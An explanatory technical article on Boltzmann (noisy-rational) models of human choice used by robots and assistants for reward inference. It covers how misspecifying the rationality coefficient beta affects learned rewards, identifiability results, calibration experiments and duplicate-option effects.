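# Misspecified Rationality Coefficients in Boltzmann Models of Humans Used by Robots and Assistants

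## How the Boltzmann model describes an imperfect person

A Boltzmann model of a person converts what the person values into probabilities of what they will do. Options the person values more get higher probabilities, but no option gets a probability of zero, so the model allows for mistakes. Designers of robots and assistants use it to predict what people will do, such as where a pedestrian will step next, and to infer what people want from their choices. The rationality coefficient, β, sets how strongly choices follow value. The chosen β is misspecified when it differs from the value that best describes the person in that situation. A robot mistakes a slip of the hand for a considered preference when β is too high, and discards much of what a careful choice reveals when β is too low.

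The model is named after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which gives the probability that a system is in a state with a given energy. In that distribution, β is the inverse of temperature, which is why some authors call a random chooser "hot."

### The formula

Suppose a person picks one option from a choice set, meaning the options the model assumes the person was choosing among. Write v(c) for the value of option c to that person. The probability of picking c is

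P(c) = exp(β · v(c)) / Σ exp(β · v(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set and makes the probabilities add up to one. For three options worth 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives these probabilities:

| β | Option worth 2 | Option worth 1 | Option worth 0 | Average value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 |

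At β = 0, the options' values have no influence on the person's choice. At β = 1, the person chooses the best option two times in three, and at β = 3, they choose the worst option roughly once in 400 choices. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1.

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves exp(β × the gap in value). Only the gaps matter, so adding ten to all three values leaves the probabilities unchanged. At β = 1, a gap of one unit gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of two units gives about 7.4 to 1. The model therefore assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which covers the training of AI systems on people's judgements, describes an alternative model in which the person errs with the same probability on every question,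 however easy.

Because β multiplies value, its size also depends on the units of value. Doubling every value has the same effect as doubling β. We can't judge how careful somebody is from β = 1 unless we know what one unit of value is worth to them.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the model's exponential form from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. The derivation fixes the average value the person loses compared with always choosing best (the last column of the table). Many probability distributions over the options share that average loss, so the derivation selects the one with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread out and adds the fewest further assumptions. This is always a Boltzmann distribution, with exactly one β for each level of average loss. If the loss exceeds that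 of random choice, β is negative, which describes a person who tends to pick the worst option.

The maximum-entropy derivation supports the Boltzmann model less strongly than it may seem to. It constrains only the average loss, whereas Simon's satisficer accepts any option above a threshold. It also favours the exponential form only when average loss is all we know. If we have already seen a pattern in someone's errors, such as reliably taking the left-hand door, maximum entropy gives no reason to ignore it.

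### Running the model forwards and backwards

Used forwards, the model predicts choices from known values. When choices unfold over time, the value of an action is the total the person can expect from that action onwards. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) applies this to figures walking through small mazes. Each straight step lowers the total by 1 and each diagonal step by √2, until the figure reaches the goal. Steps along the shortest route are the most probable, but a detour still has some probability, which is higher when β is low.

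Used backwards, the model starts from behaviour and yields a belief about goals. Bayes' rule does the work:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The first factor on the right is the forward model, and the second is the goal's prior probability. When the unknown is a set of values rather than a single destination, the same calculation is called reward inference, which means working out what a person values from their choices, demonstrations, corrections or other feedback.

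Suppose a robot starts with two equally probable hypotheses about the three options above. Under the first, the person values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0. Under the second, the values are 0, 1 and 2. The person picks A. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.67 under the first hypothesis and 0.09 under the second, so the first hypothesis now has a probability of 88 per cent. At β = 3, it has a probability of 99.8 per cent. At β = 0, it stays at 50 per cent, because a random choice carries no information about the person's values. If the person had picked B, the robot would have learned nothing at any β, because B is worth the same under both hypotheses.

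A robot that has to move around people usually needs to both infer a person's goal and predict their next steps. It infers a probability for each possible goal from the steps so far, predicts the next steps under each goal, and averages these predictions, weighted by the probability of each goal.

People seem to do something similar when they watch each other. In their first experiment, Baker and colleagues showed 16 participants short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused each animation partway, and asked how likely each goal was. Inverting a Boltzmann model closely reproduced the average answers. The best-fitting version had β = 2 and a prior probability of 0.25 that the dot would change its goal after any step. The experimenters had laid out the dot's paths, so this β measures how much noise the observers expected, which may differ from how noisily people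 move.

### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to acts that look less like choices than picking A over B does, such as grabbing a robot's arm or hitting its off switch. This requires a choice set, which the designer often has to guess, and what they call a grounding, which maps each option to a robot trajectory, meaning a complete course of behaviour over time. The mapping is necessary because a reward function can score what a robot does, but not a button press or a sentence.

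In the simplest case, a pairwise comparison, the person sees two trajectories and picks one, so the choice set is known and has two members. The probability that the person picks the first trajectory is then 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)), where the gap is the reward of the first trajectory minus that of the second. This is called the Bradley–Terry model in statistics. With a gap of one unit and β = 1, the person picks the better trajectory 73 per cent of the time.

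In a demonstration, the person shows the robot how to do the task, and the implicit choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown. A demonstration can teach a lot because the person implicitly chose one trajectory over a huge number of others. The choice set can also cause errors. If it includes smooth, fast motions that the person could never have produced with the joystick provided, the robot will treat their absence as evidence that the person did not want them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) splits a demonstration into a series of choices, one action at a time, because nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens next.

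Emergency stops show how much the model depends on the choice set. Jeon and colleagues give the person two options, to press the button or to do nothing. Pressing maps to a trajectory in which the robot freezes for the rest of the available time, and doing nothing maps to the trajectory the robot had planned. If freezing is worth 0 to the person and the rest of the plan, which runs through a vase, is worth −3, the person presses with probability 0.95 at β = 1. When the robot infers the reward from the person's choice, a press shifts its belief towards rewards under which the rest of the plan was bad, and doing nothing is mild evidence that the plan was acceptable.

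Ghosal and colleagues model the same button with a different choice set. In their model, the person can see the whole planned trajectory and chooses when to end it, so the choice set contains every possible stopping time. A press at step three of five is then also evidence that stopping at step three was better than stopping at step two or four. A robot using this model would draw a more specific conclusion from the same press, but that conclusion would be wrong if the owner simply pressed as soon as they noticed the vase.

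Jeon and colleagues apply the scheme to physical corrections, spoken instructions, praise, and even the state of a room before the robot arrives. For example, if a room has a paved path to the far side and a carpet with no footprints, people have presumably been choosing to walk around the carpet.

### Where the model came from

The ratio form comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce's 1959 book *Individual Choice Behavior*. His choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength of the available options. Setting strength equal to exp(β × value) gives the Boltzmann model.

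Luce's choice axiom has a well-known problem with near-duplicate options, which the economist Gerard Debreu pointed out in 1960. Suppose someone drives half the time and takes the bus half the time. If the city added a second, identical bus line, then under the axiom they would drive only a third of the time, which hardly anyone would do. Every Boltzmann model inherits this problem, and it matters in robotics because a choice set may contain thousands of almost identical trajectories.

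Daniel McFadden derived the same formula in a different way, described in the scientific background to the 2000 Nobel Prize in economics, which he shared. In his model, each person chooses the option with the highest utility, without error. Utility has a part the analyst can see, such as travel time and fare, and a part the analyst cannot, such as a dislike of crowds. If the hidden parts are independent across options and follow a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used for extreme values), the share of people choosing each option has exactly the Boltzmann form. The coefficient is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the hidden part, which is about 1.28 units of utility when the coefficient is 1.

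A Boltzmann model can predict a total accurately while being wrong about the people who make it up. Before the San Francisco area's BART rail system opened, McFadden used a survey and such a model to forecast its share of work trips. He recounts in Access Magazine that he predicted 6.3 percent, while the official forecast was about 15 percent, and that the true figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He adds that his forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus.

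In 2005, four years before the maze experiments, the cognitive scientists Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe described understanding other people as inverting a model of planning, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*. Researchers in robotics and machine learning reached the same idea at about the same time. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning, the recovery of a reward function from observed behaviour, assumed that the demonstrator was optimal, so a single slip would rule out the true reward. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer. A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied the maximum-entropy principle to whole sequences of decisions.

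### Two readings of β

Luce and McFadden use the same formula but interpret its probabilities differently. Luce treats choice itself as random, while McFadden treats the person as consistent and the probabilities as representing what the analyst doesn't know. The same disagreement applies to the use of β in robots, though designers seldom state it.

β can be read as a trait of the person, a measure of how careful, skilled or attentive they are, or as a measure of how well the model fits their behaviour. Baker and colleagues have an example that separates the two readings. A woman walking down the street stops, turns and runs back the way she came. If the model allows her only one fixed destination, a low β is the only possible explanation, and she comes out as an erratic walker. A model in which goals can change can also explain the turn as a change of mind. If the model allows errands along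 the way, she may have posted a letter and set off for her next stop. The β that best fits the same walk can therefore go from low to high as the list of possible goals gets longer.

People who are still learning what they like raise a similar difficulty. In one model from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula but applies it to their current estimate of the rewards, and that estimate approaches the truth over time. β then covers only the failure to act on the estimate, so the designer has to model the learning separately. A designer who leaves the learning out and fits β to someone's first week with a kitchen robot will get a low β and may conclude that the person is careless.

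If a low β is a trait of the person, it should carry over to later tasks, and the robot should keep discounting the person's actions. If it reflects poor fit, the remedy is a better model. Until there is one, the robot can treat β as model confidence, a running measure of how far to trust its own predictions. Poor fit is the safer default interpretation because every estimate of β depends on which goals and options someone included in the model. Calling a low β a trait requires further evidence that the estimate stays about the same when the task changes.

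Most work has not estimated β at all. Ghosal and colleagues sort earlier papers into those that leave the coefficient out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, and those that set it by hand to one value for every kind of feedback. Influential work on learning from human preferences by Christiano and colleagues (2017) is in the first group. Ramachandran and Amir are in the second, as are Jeon and colleagues, even though their formula for combining several kinds of feedback allows a separate β for each. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes a fixed β as the standard approach. Researchers fix β partly for convenience and partly because choices alone cannot separate it from the scale of the rewards. Estimating it therefore requires outside information, such as a calibration task in which the designer already knows what the person is trying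 to do.

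## When the coefficient's value matters and when it cancels out

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so we cannot infer the two separately from choices. Suppose Ana picks tea over coffee 88 per cent of the time. A value gap of 2 with β = 1 predicts that figure, and so does a gap of 1 with β = 2. Watching Ana for another year would give a more precise estimate of the percentage, but it would not tell the two explanations apart.

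An assistant that only has to pick a drink for Ana can ignore the difference, since she prefers tea either way. Suppose, though, that the house has run out of tea, and a trip to the shop subtracts 1.5 from the value of serving tea, in the same units as Ana's values. The assistant should go if the gap is 2 and serve coffee if the gap is 1.

If β is unknown but the same for every question, only the scale of the rewards can't be recovered from people's choices. Much less can be recovered if β can change from one question to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves this for comparisons in which each pair of options has its own multiplier, which represents how much attention people pay to the difference. Suppose people pick A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often. With one β, the two gaps in value must be equal. With separate multipliers, the first gap could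 be ten times the second if its multiplier were a tenth as large, and any values that rank A above B and B above C fit the data perfectly. If people also lean towards some options by default, whatever their value, even the ranking can't be recovered. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not resolve these ambiguities.

### What Skalse and Abate prove

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a learner's model of a person are harmless in tasks with many steps. Each task has finitely many states and actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state) and a discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The learner sees the person's policy and finds a reward function that would produce it under the learner's model of the person.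 Skalse and Abate check whether this reward function ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

If a Boltzmann model is wrong only in its value of β, the learned reward always ranks policies correctly. Suppose the person acts with β = 2 and the learner assumes β = 1. The learned rewards are then twice the true ones, apart from changes that affect neither behaviour nor the ranking. Doubling every reward doubles the expected total of every policy, so their order stays the same. In general, the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by the true β and divided by the assumed β. Skalse and Abate also prove the converse, that β is the only part of the Boltzmann model that can be wrong without losing this guarantee.

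A weaker guarantee holds under many more modelling errors: the learned reward has the same best policies as the true one. The person only has to take every action sometimes and the best action most often. Someone who picks the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses at random meets this condition. The learner would still conclude that all this person's mistakes were equally bad, which could mislead a robot that cannot carry out the best policy and must use another.

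The result about β rests on assumptions that a working robot rarely meets:

- The learner knows the person's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited data.
- The person really does follow a Boltzmann model, with one positive β in every state.
- The learner has the right discount factor and dynamics, and the robot uses the reward in the same environment.
- The learner can make the rewards as large or as small as it needs to.

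The 2022 analysis treats two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so it cannot distinguish small errors from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replace this with a distance between 0 and 1, which is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike. A wrong β gives a distance of 0, however wrong it is. But an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can, for some rewards, produce a distance of around 0.5 or more, which is very large on this scale.

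A tiny error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. Suppose the learner assumes a factor of 0.99, while the person's is 0.98. The learned reward might include a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. Under the learner's factor the two cancel, since 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the learned reward fits the observed behaviour equally well with or without them. Under the person's factor, the penalty counts for only 980, and entering the room appears to be worth 10. Scaling up both numbers can make this error as large as we like. This is a worst case that a learner considering only simple rewards might avoid, but no such worst case exists for β.

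*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also explains why we can't avoid the problem by using a model that ignores the scale of rewards. If such a model's predictions changed smoothly with the rewards, shrinking a person's rewards towards zero would leave the predictions unchanged, so they would have to match the predictions for someone whose rewards are all zero. This would be true for any person, so the model would predict the same behaviour for everybody.

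### Where the error stops cancelling

A wrong β cancels out only if the learner can stretch or shrink the rewards to compensate, and designers often prevent this by fixing the reward scale. Fixing either β or the scale and leaving the other free is sound, but fixing both is risky. If designers set β = 1 and let the rewards take any size, one unit of reward is the difference between two options that gives odds of 2.7 to 1 for the better one. Alternatively, they can fix the rewards, say with the best option at 1 and the worst at 0, and estimate β.

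Suppose a person values A, B and C at 1, 0.5 and 0 and chooses with β = 3. They pick B about 18 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 but can choose any scale infers 3, 1.5 and 0, which keeps B halfway between A and C. If A is instead fixed at 1 and C at 0, and B cannot be below 0, the model with β = 1 predicts that the person will pick B at least 21 per cent of the time. The best fit therefore puts B at 0. A robot using this reward would prefer a one-in-ten chance of A, with C otherwise, to getting B for certain, even though the person values B five times as much as that gamble. With the same values fixed, assuming β = 3 when it is really 1 puts B at about 0.75.

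An informative prior imposes the same constraint less strictly. When developers train language models on people's comparisons of answers, the standard method sets β to 1 and adds a penalty on the square of each reward. Explaining Ana's choices with a reward gap of 2 instead of 1 then quadruples the penalty, so the fit depends on the assumed β.

The value of β also matters in language-model training. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the size of this penalty does not depend on β. If the learned rewards double, the penalty counts for half as much, and training moves the model further. Some developers divide the rewards by their standard deviation to fix the scale. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this amounts to changing the weight of the penalty, so developers still have to choose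 how much the rewards should count.

When data are scarce, assuming too high a β also makes the robot certain too soon. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, under the true reward, the model gives any mistake a probability of at most exp(−β × the value lost). For a mistake that loses one unit, this maximum is 0.37 at β = 1 and 0.00005 at β = 10. With a high β, a single mistake can therefore nearly rule out the true reward, long before the learner has enough data to correct the scale. The product of β and reward appears here too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a bound for training on a limited number of noisy comparisons that depends on the noise relative to the spread of the true rewards.

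Very consistent people create a different difficulty. At β = 10, a person chooses wrongly about once in 22,000 attempts when the options differ by one unit, and about once in 485 million when they differ by two. A robot that sees a thousand answers to each comparison will probably see no mistakes, in which case it cannot tell which gap is larger. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (2026) studies how a moderator can learn players' utilities from their responses to recommendations, and it covers the limiting case. As β grows, the responses approach those of a perfect chooser, and the moderator cannot learn the utilities from a perfect chooser's responses.

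A robot that combines several kinds of feedback can get a person's priorities backwards, even with unlimited data. Suppose a person wants a robot arm to carry coffee low over the table, worth 2 to them, and away from a laptop, worth 1. The robot learns about the laptop from comparison questions, which the person answers with β = 2. It learns about the table from the person's pushes on its arm. The arm is heavy, so the person's β for pushes is only 0.5. If the robot assumes β = 1 for both, it infers a value of 2 for avoiding the laptop and 1 for staying low. If both coefficients had been wrong by the same factor, the robot would still have valued staying low more than avoiding the laptop.

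A robot that chooses its own questions needs a value for β before it gets any answers, because β determines how much it can expect to learn from each question. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low β and less informative at high β, even when the person was equally rational in both. A robot that assumes too high a β may therefore keep asking a clumsy person for demonstrations.

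A robot needs only the product of β and the reward to predict motion. If it has learned both together from people in a corridor, it can predict their movements there however it divides the product between the two. But if a designer sets the reward by hand, for example at −1 per metre walked, the scale is fixed and the predictions depend on β. Suppose one way around the robot is 2 metres longer than the other. The predicted probability that a pedestrian takes the longer way is 12 per cent at β = 1 and 2 per cent at β = 2. If the robot may enter the longer path only when this probability is below 5 per cent, it would wait at β = 1 and go at β = 2.

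### Duplicate options

Even when the designer knows the person's values, the fitted β depends on which options the model includes. Suppose two options are worth 1 and 0, and a person picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. If the model lists each option once, β = 1 fits. If it lists the worse option twice, the probability of the better one becomes exp(β) / (exp(β) + 2), and β must be about 1.7 to match the same 73 per cent.

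| Copies of the better option | Copies of the worse option | β that fits 73 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.1 |

The person behaves identically in every row, but the last row describes someone who slightly prefers the worse option. A wrong β cancels out because it multiplies every gap by the same factor, but the error from duplicates does not, because they shift each gap by an amount that depends on the number of copies. A robot that fixed β at 1 and inferred the values from the list in the last row would rank the two options in the wrong order.

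Debreu found this problem with duplicates in Luce's choice axiom. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) uses a version of the axiom to derive the exponential form, and finds the axiom compelling when actions are independent but not when they are similar. A robot's choice set may include not only near-copies but also trajectories that the person never considered. In one experiment in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), the simulated person considers only routes that end at the goal, since people often take "goal" to mean "end." The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so its choice set also includes a route that does not end there.

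Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, address near-copies by reducing the weight of each trajectory according to how many others resemble it. In their model, called LESS, the probability of a trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β · R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′),

where R is the reward and the sum runs over every trajectory ξ′ in the choice set, including ξ itself. The similarity s is 1 for trajectories with identical features, such as distance from a laptop, and falls towards 0 as the features diverge. Two exact copies each have a sum of 2, so each gets half the usual weight and together they count as one option. In the example above, this brings the fitted β back to 1. With a similarity of 0.5, the pair would count as 1.33 options. If no two trajectories are alike, LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model.

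Bobu and colleagues tested the two models on people choosing a route around an obstacle. When people had one good route on the left and one on the right, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group of 37 people had two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, LESS predicted 47.5 per cent, and 41 per cent did. This is enough to reject the Boltzmann prediction, but the group was too small to show whether people ignore near-copies completely or only mostly.

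Near-copies also distort what a robot learns from demonstrations. If many other trajectories resemble the one the person showed, the Boltzmann model gives the demonstration a low probability even under the correct reward, and the robot learns too little from it. If few do, the robot learns too much. Robots that plan in continuous space usually work with a random sample of trajectories, so how much they learn from a demonstration can depend on which trajectories are sampled.

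To measure this, Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, then repeated the inference with different random samples. In the task of avoiding a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They could not tell which model was more accurate because nobody knew the participants' true rewards. LESS also requires the designer to decide which features make two trajectories similar.

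In language-model training, each comparison involves only two answers, so near-copies affect the learned rewards through the dataset instead. The standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Adding ten rewordings of a weak answer therefore favors the answers that beat it most often, which can change the ranking when annotators disagree with each other. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that near-copies can substantially change the rewards this method learns. Like LESS, their alternative gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. In a test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard method's rewards significantly more than the weighted version's.

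## Calibrating the coefficient on tasks with a known goal

When a designer gives people a task with known rewards, only β is left to estimate. Ghosal and colleagues call estimating it this way calibration. They tested how much calibration improves reward inference, first with simulated people and then with seven real ones.

### Fitting β to a known reward

The designer tells the person what to aim for, such as two points for each step on a red tile and minus one for each step on a blue tile, and collects feedback. The fitted β is the value that makes this feedback most probable. If the person picks option c, the logarithm of its probability is

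β · r(c) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r is the assigned reward. The designer adds this up over all the person's choices and finds the β with the largest total, which is called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Ghosal and colleagues do this separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, because steering a robot may be harder than answering a question about it. The robot then uses the fitted values to infer a reward it does not know.

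At the fitted β, the model predicts the same average value as the person achieved. If the two options in every comparison differ by one unit, the fitted β depends only on the number of correct answers. Someone who picks the better option in 15 of 20 comparisons has odds of 3 to 1, so the fitted β is ln 3, or about 1.1. If they get all 20 right, the likelihood keeps rising with β and no finite β maximizes it. The designer then has to ask harder questions or put a prior on β.

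Twenty comparisons of this kind give only a rough estimate of the coefficient. With 15 right answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.1. Demonstrations can narrow the interval faster because they contain a choice at every step, though many of those choices are too easy or too unimportant to reveal much.

### What calibration gained in simulation

Ghosal and colleagues placed simulated people in 10-by-10 grids of coloured tiles. A reward function assigned a number to each of four colours, and the vector of these four numbers always had length 1. This fixed the scale, so the robot could not make up for a wrong β by rescaling the rewards. The robot received five pieces of feedback on each of four random calibration rewards, then five more on the reward it had to infer. It averaged the candidate rewards, weighted by probability, and planned the best route for that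 average.

The study compared a robot with a fitted β, one that assumed β = 1, and one that knew the true β. It measured each robot's regret, the value lost by acting on the inferred reward instead of the true one. A regret of 0 matches a robot that knows the true reward, and 1 matches random movement.

The fitted values were off by 0.05 to 0.06 on average, and the robot that used them did about as well as the one that knew the true β. The default robot did far worse when the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1 implies. When they were more careful than that, its estimates of the four numbers were less accurate, but its regret was about the same as the others', because a robot can misjudge how much worse blue is than red and still choose the right route.

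Calibration also helped with some simulated people who did not follow a Boltzmann model. One undervalued the future and paid too much attention to the most intense moments. The robot's average regret with this person was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 when it knew the exact biases. Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

The size of these gains depends on the default β. With short-sighted simulated people, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 brought the results closer to those from the fitted β, and raising it to 5 made them worse. Much of the gain therefore came from keeping the robot from overestimating β, so a designer who had chosen a lower default would have gained less from calibration.

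### Why overestimating is usually worse

A person who prefers A to B by one unit and answers with β = 0.5 will pick A 62 per cent of the time. If the robot asks the same question five times, most answers will favour B 28 per cent of the time.

Now suppose three answers favour B and two favour A. The robot considers two hypotheses, that A is better by one unit and that B is better by one unit. Each answer for B multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(β), and each answer for A divides them by the same amount, so the five answers together multiply the odds by exp(β). A robot that assumes β = 0.5 gives the wrong hypothesis, that B is better, a probability of 62 per cent, while one that assumes β = 5 gives it 99 per cent.

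Both robots think B is more likely, so they would make the same mistake if they had to choose between A and B immediately. Their difference in confidence matters when they can also wait, ask again or do something harmless. If acting on the wrong reward loses three times as much as acting on the right one gains, a robot should act only when it is at least 75 per cent sure. The first robot would hold back and the second would act.

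The table shows the results for a careless person and a careful one if the robot instead keeps asking until one hypothesis reaches 95 per cent probability.

| Person's β | Robot's assumed β | Lead the robot waits for | Average number of questions | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 answers | 22 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 answer | 1 | 38% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 answer | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 answers | 6 | almost none |

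Underestimating the careful person's β makes the robot ask five needless questions. Overestimating the careless person's β makes it stop after one answer and be wrong 38 per cent of the time, while it estimates its chance of error at less than 1 per cent. Which error is worse depends on how burdensome a question is. Five extra questions matter little for a household robot that will carry thousands of cups of coffee, but they matter a lot if the robot has to interrupt a surgeon to ask them.

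### Testing the three propositions

Ghosal and colleagues support the advice to err on the low side with three propositions. None is entirely true as stated, but a weaker version of each is true.

The first proposition fails in some cases. It holds that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the best-fitting ones, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof starts from the fact that the person chose the best option under the true reward, but then drops the sum in the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which is different for each candidate reward. Suppose tea is worth 0.8 to someone and coffee 0.6, and they pick tea. At β = 1, the true reward gives this choice a probability of 55 per cent, while a rival reward, with tea at 1 and coffee at 0, gives it 73 per cent. Both reward vectors have length 1, as in the simulations. The rival fits better at every positive β, so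 a robot might conclude that coffee is worth nothing to the person and stop buying it.

The model still won't rule out the true reward of someone who always chooses the best option. Under that reward, the best of n options has a probability of at least 1/n, and this probability never falls as β rises. The proposition also holds when the candidate rewards are mirror images, like the two hypotheses about A and B.

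According to the second proposition, the robot becomes more confident (its belief about the reward has lower entropy) as β increases. The proof covers only the two extremes. At β = 0 the robot learns nothing, and as β grows without limit it rules out every reward under which the person's choice was not the best. In between, confidence can rise and then fall. Suppose the robot is sure that the person prefers tea but does not know whether the reward gap is 0.1 or 1. After the person picks tea, the robot gives the larger gap a probability of 50 per cent at β = 0, 62 per cent at β = 3, and 50 per cent again at β = 50, where both gaps make the choice almost certain.

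When a person chooses between two options, however, a higher β always shifts the robot's belief from rewards that disagree with the answer to rewards that agree with it. The robot becomes more confident that the answer was right, which is the kind of overconfidence that caused the problems described above.

The third proposition is that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as β increases. The proof establishes only the upper limit given earlier, exp(−β × the value lost), and the likelihood itself can rise before it falls. Suppose there are ten options, one worth 1, one worth 0.9 and eight worth nothing, and the person picks the second best. Under the true reward, this choice has a probability of 10 per cent at β = 0, 35 per cent at β = 3, and 0.7 per cent at β = 50. A moderate β makes the worthless options less likely while still allowing for small mistakes.

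The upper limit is enough to support the advice, because the harm from one mistake grows without limit as β rises, while a β that is too low can at worst discard the information in a good choice.

This argument applies mainly when data are scarce. With plenty of data and a fixed scale, underestimating β can cause larger errors than overestimating it. In the earlier fixed-scale example with three options, the robot's estimate of B was further from the true value with the low β than with the high β, because the robot could explain the person's consistency only by exaggerating the gap between A and B.

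Robots can also overestimate people by assuming that they could have given any demonstration they liked. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) tested this with people who taught a robot arm three tasks, including carrying coffee upright. A robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything learned to copy their flawed demonstrations. One that tended to underestimate what they could demonstrate inferred the reward more accurately and had lower regret.

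### When the true value does not come out best

Two experiments suggest that a robot can do better with a wrong β than with the true one. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) trained their learner on every pairing of true and assumed β, using four values that produced behaviour ranging from random to optimal. They repeated this with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds, and measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the true one. Overall, a slight underestimate seemed better than an overestimate.

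The second experiment concerns a different coefficient. Jeon and colleagues use β₀ for how well people choose the type of feedback, and a separate β for how well they carry out each type. A person's choice between pushing a robot and switching it off gives the robot information. In Jeon and colleagues' example, the robot is near lava. If every possible push would send it through the lava, a sensible person switches it off. A robot that knows the person could have pushed it can then be more confident that lava is bad.

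Jeon and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong β₀ by simulating people with various true values, including zero, and robots that assumed values from 0 to 10. Averaged over 50 random rewards, the errors were worst when the person picked the type of feedback at random and the robot treated the pick as meaningful. If the person chose the type with at least moderate care, a wrong β₀ changed the robot's beliefs very little. The researchers conclude that it is safer to ignore the type of feedback when people are poor at choosing it.

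The true β₀ did not always give the lowest regret. This is surprising, because a robot that updates its beliefs correctly and then makes the best decision should do at least as well on average with the true value as with any other. The way Jeon and colleagues calculated regret may explain this. Their formula averages over all the rewards the robot considers possible, weighted by its belief, as if the robot picked one at random and acted on it. A robot that acts this way can benefit from overconfidence.

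With the five comparisons at β = 0.5, the majority in a 3 to 2 split is right 62 per cent of the time. A robot with the true β gives the majority's hypothesis a probability of 62 per cent, so if it picks at random according to its belief, it is right 53 per cent of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). If it assumes β = 5 instead, it almost always picks the majority's hypothesis and is right 62 per cent of the time. But a robot that always acts on the more likely hypothesis is right 62 per cent of the time with either β, so overconfidence gives it no advantage.

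The same principle applies to the result with few demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues approximate the robot's belief instead of calculating it exactly, and a low β may compensate for errors in the approximation. They also measure something other than the value of the robot's best decision. Neither experiment is a reason to prefer a wrong β when the true one is known. When the true β is uncertain, the robot can consider several values, weighted by their probabilities, which is better founded than picking a low one as a precaution.

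### Which question the robot asks

An example shows why a robot can learn more from comparisons than from demonstrations when β is low. Suppose a person wants the lights either bright or dim. They can choose from ten settings: fully bright, fully dim, four slightly brighter than now and four slightly dimmer. The full settings are worth 2 if they match the person's wish and −2 if they do not, and the slight ones are worth 0.2 or −0.2.

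At β = 0.5, the person usually picks one of the eight slight settings, which are weak evidence of what they want. The robot's best guess after such a demonstration is right 64 per cent of the time. If the robot instead asks the person to choose between fully bright and fully dim, its best guess is right 88 per cent of the time, because the person can no longer pick a slight setting.

A drawback of comparisons is that the robot must choose what to ask about. If it does not know whether the person cares about light, temperature or noise, a question about light has only a one in three chance of being relevant. A careful person's demonstration would reveal both what they care about and what they prefer. In a small mathematical example with this structure, Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations became more useful than comparisons once β rose above about 1.

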